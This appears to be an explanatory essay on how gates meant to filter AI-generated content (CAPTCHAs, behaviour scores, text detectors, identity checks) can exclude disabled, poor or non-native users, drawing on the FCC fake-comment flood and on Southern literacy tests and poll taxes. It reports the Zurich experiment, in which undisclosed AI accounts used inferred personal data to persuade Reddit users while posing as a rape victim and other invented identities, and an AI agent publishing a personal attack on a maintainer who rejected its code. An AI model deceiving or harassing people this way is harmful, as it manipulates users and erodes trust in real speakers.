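# Equity risks of gating online participation to filter out AI-generated content

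## Why sites gate participation, and the two errors a gate can make

A participation gate is a condition that a person must meet before a website or a public process lets them read, post, vote or comment. Some gates require a working email address or a solved CAPTCHA, an automated puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Others require a phone number, a fee, an identity document, an iris scan, or a passing score from an AI-text detector, which is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. People who fail at a gate have usually not had the chance to post anything, whereas moderators act on what someone has already posted.

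Sites gate participation to keep out spam, fake accounts and, increasingly, AI-generated text and activity. Every gate also turns away some real people. If those people share a disability, a language or a low income, a rule that mentions none of these things can still exclude them as a group, much as literacy tests and poll taxes once kept eligible Americans from voting. Whether a gate is worth using depends on how bad the problem is, how much of it the gate stops, and whom it excludes.

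### Testing the person and testing the text

Gates can test either the visitor or what the visitor wrote. People often confuse the two because both are meant to keep AI out. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University, points out that labels, watermarks and edit histories authenticate content but don't show who is behind it. She has a stake in the matter because she co-authored the 2024 proposal for personhood credentials, which digitally prove that their holder is a person and reveal nothing else.

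A verified person can still post AI-generated text. Lorenzo Porcelli, an independent researcher, proposes in *Clear Human Web* (2026) that sites open only to browsers and programs that a person vouches for, but he concedes that "a page a person vouches for may be written by a machine." His scheme also lets a person send a program in their place, within a fixed quota. Conversely, a bot that pastes in sentences a human wrote will pass any test of the text.

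So the right kind of gate depends on the complaint. Checking passports will not help much if members of a poetry forum are tired of machine-written poems, because a verified person can still post them. If one party is voting a thousand times in a poll, the site needs to stop the repeat voting, whether a person or a program is casting the votes.

Security researchers call the second problem a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many people to gain their combined influence. Polls, ratings, petitions and public comment dockets are all exposed to it because they count participants or at least give weight to numbers. Porcelli recounts the computer scientist John Douceur's basic result that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities. SybilGuard, which proposes a defence based on the pattern of links between users instead, accepts that an authority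 giving each person one credential would easily control the attacks. But it notes that it is hard to establish one body that every user trusts, and that demanding sensitive information scares users away.

Showing that a person is present also does not stop a Sybil attack, because without a limit per person, one real person could vouch for any number of accounts.

### Fake comments in the 2017 net neutrality docket

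The largest documented case of this kind predates ChatGPT by five years. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, took public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster speeds. It received more than 22 million comments. After an investigation, the New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

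*New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021), an Associated Press story on the findings, breaks down the comments. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments for the repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million against it. The attorney general's office could not identify who sent a further 1.6 million comments in favour of net neutrality, many of which carried mailing addresses outside the United States. Without all of these, a little over four million comments remain, roughly one in five.

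The industry campaign worked through lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketers. These firms copied names and addresses they already held and claimed the people had agreed to join. One used details stolen in a data breach and posted online. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reports that three of the firms had worked on more than 100 other campaigns, with about a million fake comments in other rulemakings and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

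The FCC case is strong evidence that an open public process can attract Sybil attacks large enough to swamp everyone else. It is weaker evidence for any particular gate. An AI-text detector would have been irrelevant, and a form asking for a name and address would have let the industry's comments through because they used real people's details. The FCC would have needed proof that each comment came from the person named on it, which demands much more of the public.

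A post on Schneier on Security (2021), the blog of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, pointed out that investigators caught the 2017 flood of comments because it was relatively crude, and that AI would make it possible to produce just as many comments that seem genuine.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on Change My View

An experiment on Change My View, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, tested something close to that prediction at a far smaller scale. Users there post an opinion and invite counterarguments, then award a "delta" to any reply that shifts their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the forum without telling anyone. The forum's rules forbade AI-generated comments, and Reddit learned of the experiment only after it was over, 404 Media reported.

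The researchers' draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they assigned each post at random to one of three treatments. In the first, language models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the team used a model it had further trained on comments that had won deltas. The system produced sixteen candidate replies, and a language model judged them in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

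The personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%. Ordinary members' replies earned them about 3% of the time. These numbers call for some caution because the team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, dropping every post that later disappeared. The figure for members comes from their ordinary activity, and the team did not randomly assign anyone to write the competing replies. A delta in a debating forum may also reflect appreciation of a reply more than a lasting change of mind.

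The researchers also report an observation more relevant to gating, which is that no user in four months raised the concern that AI might have written the comments.

The accounts also pretended to be people they were not. The moderators' list, which appears in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), includes a rape victim, a trauma counselor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The practice was common. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the archive that the moderators released, which holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. They found that 43% of the comments claimed some personal, professional or demographic identity in the first person. (Press counts of the comments vary. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*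 has more than 1,700.)

A CAPTCHA probably would not have stopped these accounts. They were only partly automated, and a researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted, so a human was always available to solve the puzzle. A limit of one account per verified person would have cut the 33 accounts to the number of people on the team, but each of them could still have posted machine-written replies under an invented life story. Only a test of the text would have addressed what the forum's rule forbade, and it would have had to catch comments that a large and argumentative membership missed.

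### What the traffic and web-content figures count

Arguments for gates often open with the claim that bots now outnumber people online, which is true of web traffic. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) attributes a little over 53% of web traffic in 2025 to automated programs, up from 51% in 2024. Imperva sells protection against bots, but other measurements support its finding. According to IBM's *The web's top user?*, the public tracker run by Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, showed bots making 57.6% of requests in June 2026.

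Traffic figures count requests, which browsers and programs send to fetch pages or files, rather than posts, votes or accounts. One person can set off many requests. IBM's Sandi Besen gives the example of someone who puts one question to a research agent, which then runs something like 20 searches. Many other automated requests copy content. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, report for Cloudflare that 52% of requests from crawlers, the programs that fetch pages in bulk, were for collecting AI training data in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. A crawler can download an entire forum every night without posting anything. Traffic figures are therefore relevant to gates that control reading, where publishers have a real grievance about cost and lost visitors, but they are almost no help in estimating how many comments or votes come from machines.

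Sign-ups would be a better measure, but good numbers are scarce. In August 2026 Michael Szell, who helps run datasci.social, a server on the social network Mastodon, reported that attempted sign-ups by AI bots had risen by more than 1,000% within weeks. The server added a rule admitting only humans. "They won't care, but it's now explicit," Szell (2026) wrote. He gave no starting figure, so the rise could mean dozens of attempts or many thousands.

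Estimates of AI-written web pages measure something different again. The most cited comes from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, in which Dolezal and colleagues (2026) examined English-language sites from the Internet Archive and classified about 35% of the websites newly published by mid-2025 as fully or partly AI-generated. The share was essentially zero before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

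AI-generated content makes up a smaller share of the web as a whole than of new sites. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, had collected in July 2026. They found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release the figure was 35%, which matches Dolezal's, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated about 24% for August 2026. The two teams used the same archive and, in part, the same detector, but their methods differed. Visokay's team covered every language, left out very short pages, weighted its sample to match the whole archive and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, while Bestvater's team at Pew reported the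 raw share of pages that its detector flagged. Both estimates may be off by a few points, but both teams found a steep rise.

None of these studies measured posts or comments. Common Crawl holds only publicly accessible pages, and Pew Research Center notes in its methodology that sites requiring a login are probably underrepresented. Much online discussion takes place on those sites.

A page that contains AI text can still have a real person behind it. Visokay and colleagues found the highest share of AI text, 27.5%, on the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, against 11.6% on the most central sites. The poorly linked sites are largely those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and the team's examples include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. A gate that tests the text might reject a hairdresser who used a chatbot to write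 her "about us" page, even though a gate that tests the person would admit her.

### What it costs to have no gate

Leaving participation open to everyone isn't neutral, because floods of fake comments also silence people. When the New York report came out, Attorney General Letitia James said that Americans' voices were "being drowned out by masses of fake comments", in a statement carried by the Buffalo public radio station WBFO (2021). The FCC received four million apparently genuine comments, but about four out of five comments in the docket were fake.

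The loss is probably uneven. A trade association can reach a regulator through lawyers, lobbyists and meetings. Most people have only the comment form, so they lose the most when officials stop believing the comments. The 2017 campaigns also wronged people more directly by using their names on the public record to support a position they may not have held.

Bots can also drive people away. DiResta describes how operators used them during the 2010s to harass people out of conversations and to make opinions look more popular than they were. In her recent example, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a charting project that anyone can contribute to. When the maintainer Scott Shambaugh declined it, the agent published a blog post attacking him personally. DiResta argues that doing nothing leaves ordinary people to protect themselves from scams and fraud. That seems right,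 but she gives examples without figures, and it remains unclear how many people have left a forum because of bots, or who they were.

Letting bots in can also damage trust. After the Zurich experiment came to light, Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on Change My View would trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose without that trust. The bots' invented identities make this problem worse for some members than for others. Once readers know that a program has posed as a rape survivor, they may suspect that real survivors who speak up are programs too.

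### False rejection and false acceptance

A gate can make two errors. It can refuse real people, and the share of them it refuses is the false rejection rate. It can also let through bots or fake accounts, and the share of those it lets through is the false acceptance rate. Many gates compute a score and compare it with a cut-off the operator chooses. A stricter cut-off stops more bots but also refuses more people, and only a better test can lower both rates at once.

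If a gate tests the text and refuses a real person who submitted a chatbot's draft, that counts as a false rejection under this definition, because the gate has kept out a person. This is so even though the detector was right about the draft and some sites will want that outcome.

An overall rate can hide large differences between groups because it is an average weighted by group size. If a gate refuses a share *r₁* of one group and *r₂* of another, and the groups make up shares *w₁* and *w₂* of everyone, the overall rate is *w₁r₁* + *w₂r₂*. When *w₂* is small, *r₂* can be very high without raising the overall rate much.

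The error rates of AI-text detectors vary with the kind of writing they judge. Visokay and colleagues tested several detectors on texts of known origin. One of them, Binoculars, recognised only about 15% of the non-English AI-generated text in a multilingual benchmark, so they did not use it on non-English pages. Another, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged human writing less often than Binoculars on government and university sites, but more often on .com sites. An operator choosing between the two could not tell which would make fewer false accusations without knowing whose writing it would judge.

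A gate can refuse few people overall and still refuse many in a smaller group. Suppose a site with 1,000,000 human users introduces a gate. It refuses 2% of 900,000 of them, or 18,000 people. The other 100,000 have more trouble with it, perhaps because they use a screen reader or an old phone, and it refuses 15% of them, or 15,000 people. In total, the gate refuses 33,000 people, or 3.3%, so the site could truthfully announce that almost 97% of people get through. But the smaller group, which is 10% of the people, makes up about 45% of those refused, and its members are seven and a half times as likely to be refused as everyone else.

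The site's gain depends on how many bots pass the gate. If 20% pass, 100,000 bots get in alongside 967,000 people, and the bots' share falls from 33% to about 9%. Many operators would accept turning away 33,000 people for that reduction. Now suppose the bots improve until 90% pass the same gate.

| | No gate | 20% of bots pass | 90% of bots pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| People admitted | 1,000,000 | 967,000 | 967,000 |
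| People refused | 0 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| Bots admitted | 500,000 | 100,000 | 450,000 |
| Bots as a share of those admitted | 33% | 9% | 32% |
| People as a share of those refused | n/a | 8% | 40% |

Bots again make up about 32% of those admitted, nearly the same share as at the start, and the gate still refuses the same 33,000 people. An operator who responds by tightening the cut-off will probably refuse even more people, and the increase may well fall on the group that was already struggling.

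The operator may not notice any of this. A site's logs record the total number of refusals, 433,000 in the first case and 83,000 in the second, without separating people from bots. If the site could reliably tell them apart, it would have admitted the people. The operator may be tempted to report the whole total as bots blocked. To measure the false rejection rate, the operator has to recruit participants already known to be human, send them through the gate, and include enough from each group to detect a difference between 2% and 15%.

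## How literacy tests and poll taxes kept eligible voters out

From about 1890 to 1965, election officials in the American South turned away Black applicants far more often than white ones, under rules that never mentioned race. Depending on the state, a person who wanted to vote had to read a passage of law, explain it, pay a tax, or do all three. These rules are among the best documented of the qualifications that looked neutral on paper, because courts and Congress later collected extensive evidence on how officials applied them, and economists have since estimated how many votes they prevented.

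### Why the rules did not mention race

The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids the federal government and the states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Black men voted in large numbers afterward. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012) puts their turnout in 1876 at 75% in Louisiana and 78% in South Carolina. White Democrats regained control of the Southern states during the 1870s, partly through violence and fraud, but rival parties still won between a third and a half of the vote for governor in the 1880s. To end that competition by law, Democrats needed voting rules that excluded Black voters without mentioning race.

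Literacy tests were an effective way to exclude Black voters. Before the Civil War, most slave states had made it a crime to teach Black people to read. In 1890, more than two-thirds of Black adults could not read or write in each of seven states that adopted tests, compared with less than a quarter of white adults, according to *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*, the U.S. Supreme Court's 1966 ruling on the Voting Rights Act. An honest examiner who tested every adult in these states would still have refused Black applicants more than two and a half times as often as white ones.

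Defenders of the rules said they wanted an informed electorate and honest elections, and some were sincere. Gray and Jenkins (2024) note in *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* that many northeastern and western states, not just southern ones, adopted literacy tests, partly to hold down immigrant voting and partly because reformers thought responsible voters needed to be able to read.

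Southern politicians often stated their aims openly. Senator Ben Tillman told South Carolina's constitutional convention of 1895 that the literacy test was meant to take the vote from as many Black people as national law allowed. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) quotes a delegate to Virginia's convention of 1901–02 who had promised his county that he would disenfranchise every Black voter he could, "and as few white people as possible."

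### At the registration office

The details varied by state and decade, but the process usually began with the poll tax. All eleven states of the former Confederacy charged one at some point, generally $1 to $2 a year. According to Gray and Jenkins, a dollar around 1900 was worth about $30 in 2022 money. Voters often had to pay six to nine months before the election and then show the receipt.

Some states let unpaid poll tax accumulate. If a state charged $1.50 a year and set no limit on arrears, a man who had missed ten years would have owed $15, roughly $450 in 2022 money, before he could vote, and many sharecroppers handled very little cash.

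Louisiana's test came next and required applicants to "give a reasonable interpretation" of any section of the state or federal constitution. The registrar picked the section and decided whether the answer was good enough. In *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana gave two examples of sections a registrar might choose. One lets judges issue "writs of mandamus, certiorari, prohibition, quo warranto" and other orders. The other concerns everyone's natural right to worship God as their conscience dictates. The court thought the second was harder to interpret, although its words are much plainer.

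In Panola County, Mississippi, the registrar asked Black applicants to interpret a provision about the interest rate on the "Chickasaw School Fund". Elsewhere, according to Cascio and Washington, registrars asked "Who was the Creator?" and "Are all people born alike?" Applicants could not prepare for such questions, and a registrar could call any answer wrong.

Registrars also marked the tests inconsistently. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts that one white applicant in Louisiana satisfied the registrar by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". An Alabama registrar filled out the entire form for a white applicant who had never finished first grade. The registrar of Forrest County, Mississippi, rejected six Black applicants with bachelor's degrees, three of whom also had master's degrees. Registrars failed other Black applicants for mispronouncing or misspelling a word, or for not calculating their age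 to the exact day.

Because a fair reading test would also have excluded many white men, states added ways around it. An "understanding" clause let a man who could not read qualify by explaining a passage the registrar read to him. Tillman assured the South Carolina delegates that this was not fraud: "It is just simply showing partiality, perhaps". South Carolina also let men who could not read qualify if they owned $300 worth of property and had paid the taxes on it.

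A grandfather clause exempted men who had been able to vote before a certain date, along with their descendants. Oklahoma chose January 1, 1866, four years before the Fifteenth Amendment, so hardly any Black man in the state had an ancestor who could have voted by then.

Some places required applicants to have a registered voter vouch for them. Where almost no Black residents were on the rolls, Black applicants had almost nobody to ask. The rule therefore preserved the existing imbalance, even if officials applied it honestly. An online community that admits only friends of existing members could have the same problem.

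An applicant who failed had little practical recourse. From 1957, the Justice Department could sue on voters' behalf, but its lawyers sometimes spent as many as 6,000 hours reviewing registration records for a single trial. In Dallas County, Alabama, which includes Selma, four years of litigation and two court findings of widespread discrimination raised the number of Black registered voters from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black residents of voting age.

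Legislators and local officials also worked around court rulings. When a federal appeals court ordered Forrest County to give Black applicants the same help and leniency about errors that white applicants had received, the Mississippi legislature responded by requiring all applicants to complete the form without help or error. The new rule applied to everyone, but white voters who had registered with help were already on the rolls. Elsewhere, officials closed the registration office.

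### Registration before and after

When Louisiana adopted its grandfather clause in 1898, about 44% of its registered voters were Black, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. United States* (1965). Later figures for the state instead measure the share of Black adults who were registered. That share was 31.7% in 1956 and 31.8% in 1965, even though Congress had passed three civil rights acts in between to make voting lawsuits easier.

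In Mississippi in 1964, about 6.4% of voting-age Black residents were registered, and the rate for white residents was at least about 50 percentage points higher. Congress ended literacy tests in August 1965. NBER's *Valuing the Vote*, a digest of Cascio and Washington's research, reports that by 1967 more than half of Black residents had registered in every Southern state, including Mississippi.

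Low registration rates reflected people who never applied as well as those who were refused. In the Louisiana case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the interpretation test deterred Black residents from attempting to register. A count of rejected forms would have missed them. Similarly, if an operator measures false rejections only among people who try the gate, the rate omits those who don't try because they expect to fail or have heard from friends that it isn't worth it.

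### How courts and Congress ended the rules

The Supreme Court struck down the exemptions first. In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), it rejected Oklahoma's grandfather clause because the cut-off date had no plausible purpose other than to separate voters by race. Oklahoma then passed a law that kept everyone who had voted in 1914 on the rolls and gave other qualified people less than two weeks in 1916 to register or permanently lose the vote. The Court did not strike down that law until 1939. In 1921, Louisiana replaced its own grandfather clause with the interpretation test, which had first been used elsewhere to let white men vote, and used it to keep Black voters out.

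Court rulings on literacy tests depended on how much discretion the tests gave officials. *Literacy Test*, an entry in a legal reference work, contrasts two Supreme Court decisions. In 1949 the Court affirmed a ruling against a requirement to "understand and explain" an article of the federal Constitution, because it left so much to the registrar's judgment. In *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections* (1959), the Court unanimously upheld a North Carolina requirement to read and write. Nobody had shown that officials applied it unequally, and the Court held that a state could use a literacy test if it applied the test equally and did not intend it to discriminate.

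*Lassiter* gives the most defensible argument for gates, which is that unequal results alone do not condemn a test if it measures something relevant and everyone takes the same one. The problem was that the excluded voters, or the Justice Department acting for them, had to prove discrimination county by county while registrars kept refusing people.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 reversed that burden. It suspended tests in any place that had used one and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered by November 1964 or voted in that month's presidential election. Federal examiners could register people directly in these places. Before enforcing any new voting rule, the places covered also had to satisfy the Attorney General or a federal court that the rule would not discriminate.

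In *Katzenbach*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected South Carolina's argument that Congress had overstepped its powers. Part of its reasoning went further than *Lassiter*. Southern states had let illiterate white people register for decades, so a literacy test would preserve the old advantage even if officials applied it fairly from then on. The Court considered it too harsh to make every voter register again. Congress extended the ban on tests to the whole country in 1970.

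The poll tax ended separately. Several Southern states had repealed theirs by the early 1950s. The Twenty-Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1964, banned the tax in federal elections, and *Harper v. Virginia Board of Elections* (1966) extended the ban to state and local elections.

### How much the rules reduced voting

Some scholars doubted that the laws had much effect. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that they mostly confirmed what had already happened, since few Black or poor white Southerners were voting by the time the laws passed.

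Naidu tested whether poll taxes and literacy tests reduced turnout by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border between 1870 and 1920. Such counties tend to have similar farmland, labour markets and racial attitudes, so if turnout falls on one side just after that state passes a law, the law is a likely cause. Each additional poll tax or literacy test reduced turnout by 8% to 12% in presidential elections, 10% to 15% in congressional elections and 20% to 22% in elections for governor. These are percentages of the existing turnout, so a 10% fall from a turnout of 60% would leave 54%.

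Turnout in the paired counties was not diverging before the laws took effect, and a placebo comparison between neighbouring counties in the same state showed no effect. This is good evidence against Key's view. But states often adopted the two kinds of law close together, so the design cannot reliably show which reduced turnout more. It also cannot rule out the influence of other state measures passed at the same time.

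Gray and Jenkins studied elections for president and governor in all fifty states from 1870 to 1970. They compared turnout in the same state with and without each rule, adjusting for changes that affected the whole country. Turnout was about 18 percentage points lower with a poll tax and about 8 points lower with a Southern literacy test. Outside the South, the difference with a literacy test was less than one point and could not be distinguished from zero. Gray and Jenkins describe their findings as suggestive because states did not adopt these rules at random.

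Rules with similar wording had very different effects in different places. Outside the South, nearly everyone could eventually read, and officials enforced the tests weakly. Over the century, the poll tax seems to have kept more people from voting than the tests did, even though it was a small fee and required much less judgement from an official than an interpretation test. But inflation steadily reduced its real cost, and by the 1960s civil rights groups regarded the literacy test as the larger obstacle.

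The rules also stopped many white people from voting. Southern leaders were mostly willing to accept this, and some Democrats probably welcomed it, because poor white voters had supported rival parties. From 1904 to 1948, turnout in presidential elections averaged under 26% in the South and 67% elsewhere. The historian Michael Perman, whom Gray and Jenkins quote, wrote that elections under the laws became "quieter and more orderly", with far fewer people attending, so the system would have seemed successful to anyone who judged it only by how orderly it was.

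### What followed the end of the tests

Cascio and Washington studied the removal of literacy tests. In the seven Southern states where the Voting Rights Act ended the tests, Black registration rose from 33.8% in 1964 to 56.5% in 1968. In the four Southern states without tests, it rose from 60% to 71.4%. The rise was about 11 percentage points larger where the tests had ended. This difference is a rough measure of the tests' effect, and it also includes the effect of the federal examiners sent under the same law.

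"Valuing the Vote" examines whether the new voters gained anything beyond the ballot. It tracks the money that state governments passed to local ones between 1957 and 1982, mostly for schools. This money shifted towards counties with larger Black populations, and more so in the states that had lost their literacy tests. For every additional ten percentage points in a county's Black population share, state funding per person grew by an extra 5%. In the average county of those states, this came to about 12%.

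The study accounts for school desegregation and local poverty, among other things, but acknowledges that it cannot prove the two groups of states would otherwise have followed the same path. Its result is consistent with what Naidu found for the earlier period, when Black schools lost between 10% and 23% of their teachers per child after disenfranchisement and white schools lost none. People refused at the registration office lost their say in the next election, and officials could more easily ignore them when dividing up public money.

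### Voter identification laws as a counterexample

Modern voter identification laws suggest that paperwork requirements do not always exclude large numbers of people. *Strict Id Laws Don't Stop Voters* (Cantoni and Pons, 2021) followed US voters from 2008 to 2018 in a data set of 1.6 billion observations. It compared changes in registration and turnout in states that began to require identification with changes in states that did not. Neither registration nor turnout fell as a result of the laws, and this held for men and women, for every racial and age group, and for supporters of each party.

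Fraga and Miller (2021) studied people who voted without identification in 2016 under an exception and found that they were disproportionately Black and Latino. Hardship was not the most common reason people gave for lacking identification, but voters who reported hardships were less likely to vote in an election with a strict requirement than voters who had previously shown identification.

Both findings can be true. Suppose that 1% of a group's registered voters have no acceptable document and that half of them stay home because of it. This lowers the group's turnout by at most half a percentage point, and a modest campaign to help people get identification, or anger at the law, could bring in enough other voters to hide the loss. The law would still have stopped some people from voting, and they would not be a random sample.

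This is a reason not to assume that an online gate is harmful because of the form of its rule. Every voter had to pay a poll tax every year, whereas most people already have an identity document for other reasons. Checking a document also leaves less to the clerk's opinion than marking an essay on the constitution. The number of people a document requirement excludes depends heavily on how many lack the document and how hard it is to get.

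### Five features to look for in a gate

The Southern rules had five features that helped a neutral-looking qualification exclude people. Each suggests a question about online gates.

| Feature | In Southern registration | Question to ask of an online gate |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy stands in for the real qualification | Reading stood in for being a responsible voter | Does passing show that someone is a person, or only that they have good eyesight or a recent phone? |
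| Officials have discretion | The registrar chose the question and marked the answer | Who sets the cut-off, and can they change it without telling anyone? |
| Some groups are exempt | Grandfather and property clauses let white men skip the test | Who can skip the check, and whom does that leave to face it? |
| Compliance costs money or time | Poll taxes fell due months ahead, sometimes with arrears | What must a person buy, learn or wait for? |
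| Refusal has no workable appeal | Lawsuits took years | Can someone reverse a mistake before the discussion or vote is over? |

A single one of these features can be enough to keep people out, but it does not always do much damage. Literacy tests in the North and West used the same proxy as Southern ones, with almost no measurable effect on turnout. The poll tax, however, kept eligible voters out through its cost, without any trick questions. Paid verification on a social network would raise the same issue of cost, though users usually have much less at stake.

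A proxy matters most when groups differ in their ability to meet it for reasons unrelated to the real qualification. If an AI-text detector misjudges people writing in a second language more often than native speakers, it can exclude them even if no one intends it to. In the South, the proxy created a gap between groups, and officials' discretion then widened it.

Exemptions are easy to overlook because they look like a courtesy. A forum might ask only new accounts to prove they are human, to avoid annoying regular members. This sensibly reduces the number of people it wrongly refuses. But if the regulars are mostly from one country or social group, newcomers from elsewhere will bear nearly all the burden, and the most influential members will never find out how badly the gate works.

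### Where the comparison with online gates fails

The rulings and studies above are about elections. Extending them to websites is an analogy, and it has serious weaknesses.

The most obvious difference is intent. Tillman and his allies wanted to exclude Black voters and chose rules that would do so. Website operators who install CAPTCHAs generally want to stop spam, and each real person they turn away is usually a lost reader or customer, so they have a reason to fix the mistakes they find. Registrars had the opposite incentive, and many kept inventing obstacles after the courts had removed the old ones. It would be unfair, and probably inaccurate, to say that an ordinary website runs a literacy test in this sense.

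Even well-intentioned rules can exclude people unintentionally. Many of the white people who lost the vote were not the intended targets of literacy tests and poll taxes, but were kept out because they were poor or could not read.

The problem that online gates address is also much better documented than the fraud used to justify voting restrictions, as the fake comments in the FCC's net neutrality docket show. In the South, some of the worst election fraud came from the party that wrote the new voting rules, and preventing fraud could not explain why a registrar would reject a graduate and accept an answer of three misspelled words. Someone who opposes gates because of this history still has to say what should be done about fake comments.

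Adult citizens have a constitutional right to vote without racial discrimination, but nobody has a comparable right to post in a particular poetry forum. An election also binds even the people whom officials kept from voting. The Fifteenth Amendment restrains governments, whereas private owners run most online gates. These owners have broad freedom to choose their members, although anti-discrimination laws can still apply to them.

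People refused by one website can often use another. A Black resident of Dallas County had no second registration office to try, except by moving. Some people did move, and Naidu found that the Black population of affected counties fell by about 4% relative to neighbouring ones. Online, a new forum may be a poor substitute if everyone a person wants to talk to is on the old one, and there may be no alternative at all if most sites adopt the same gate.

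The comparison with voting is considerably stronger when a public body runs the gate than when a private forum does. A regulator that takes comments on a proposed rule is part of the government, its decision binds everyone, and people who cannot get into its docket have no other docket to use. Commenting still differs from voting because officials need not follow the majority of comments. The comparison is stronger still for an online petition or consultation whose organisers count each response.

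Online exclusion is harder to detect than exclusion by Southern registrars, who left written records. After Congress gave the Attorney General access to local voting records in 1960, federal lawyers could compare a white applicant's accepted answer with a Black applicant's rejected one. An automated gate applies the same cut-off to everyone, which rules out favors such as helping a friend with the form. But it may keep only a score and a refusal, with no information about who the person was, and outsiders usually have no right to see even that.

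## CAPTCHAs and behaviour scores

Most people have encountered CAPTCHAs, a type of participation gate. Programs can now solve many of these puzzles, and anyone can buy a correct answer for half a cent or less, but some disabled people still can't solve them at all. Newer versions mostly replace the puzzle with a score based on the visitor's browser and behaviour. Most people then have no puzzle to solve, but anyone with a low score has a hard time finding out why.

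### How a CAPTCHA works

A website, or a company working for it, generates a challenge and keeps the right answer. If the visitor's reply matches, the company issues a token, a short code that the website checks before it accepts the form. The token shows that someone or something answered correctly, but it doesn't show who answered or verify the name on the form.

A CAPTCHA must be a challenge that a computer can set and mark but cannot solve. Distorted text once worked because programs could draw warped letters much more easily than they could read them. The search engine AltaVista introduced the first such test in 1997, according to *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* in Communications of the ACM, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University named such tests CAPTCHAs a few years later.

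Then programs learned to read the letters, and sites responded by distorting them more. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the consortium that sets web standards, says the distortion eventually defeats even people with good eyesight. People's answers to the puzzles may also have sped up the decline of CAPTCHAs. Google, which bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, used those answers to label images and train machine-learning systems, which W3C suggests was a "classic vicious cycle".

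Making a CAPTCHA harder only works while programs are worse at it than nearly everyone. People vary a lot in how well they see, hear, read and move a mouse. Once a program does better than the tenth of visitors who do worst at it, any puzzle hard enough to stop the program will also stop those visitors.

### From puzzles to scores

After distorted text, CAPTCHAs moved to image grids, in which visitors picked out the squares with buses or traffic lights. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 put a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot" in front of the grid. Ticking the box proves very little by itself, but according to W3C, the service used that moment to collect mouse movements, the browser's language and plugins, and every cookie Google had placed in the browser in the previous six months. Only visitors who didn't look ordinary had to solve a puzzle.

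reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, has no puzzle. It gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, where a low score means a probable bot. Google suggests a cut-off of 0.5, but each website chooses its own and decides what happens to people below it. It can ask for a second form of identification, send the post to a moderator or simply refuse. Turnstile, a rival from Cloudflare, mainly checks whether the browser looks genuine.

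Scoring is now the usual method. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, looked for four major CAPTCHA services on the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found at least one on 35,786 of them. About 67% of these used reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors, 25% used v2, 5% used Turnstile and 3% used hCaptcha, which relies on image puzzles. The real totals are probably higher, because many sites put the test on a sign-up page that the team did not visit.

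### Who fails the puzzles

Even people without a known disability fail often. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) paid 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to solve ten CAPTCHAs each. They correctly solved about 81% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles and 71% of hCaptcha's harder ones. Ticking the checkbox took a median of 3.7 seconds, while image puzzles took 15 to 32 seconds on average.

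Older participants were slower on every type of CAPTCHA but one. The study probably understates the problem, since only 58 of the 1,400 people in the study and a follow-up were 60 or over, and people who make a living from small online tasks have had plenty of practice. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a large study of reCAPTCHA v2, found that people got faster with practice, taking 35% longer over their first checkbox than over their tenth.

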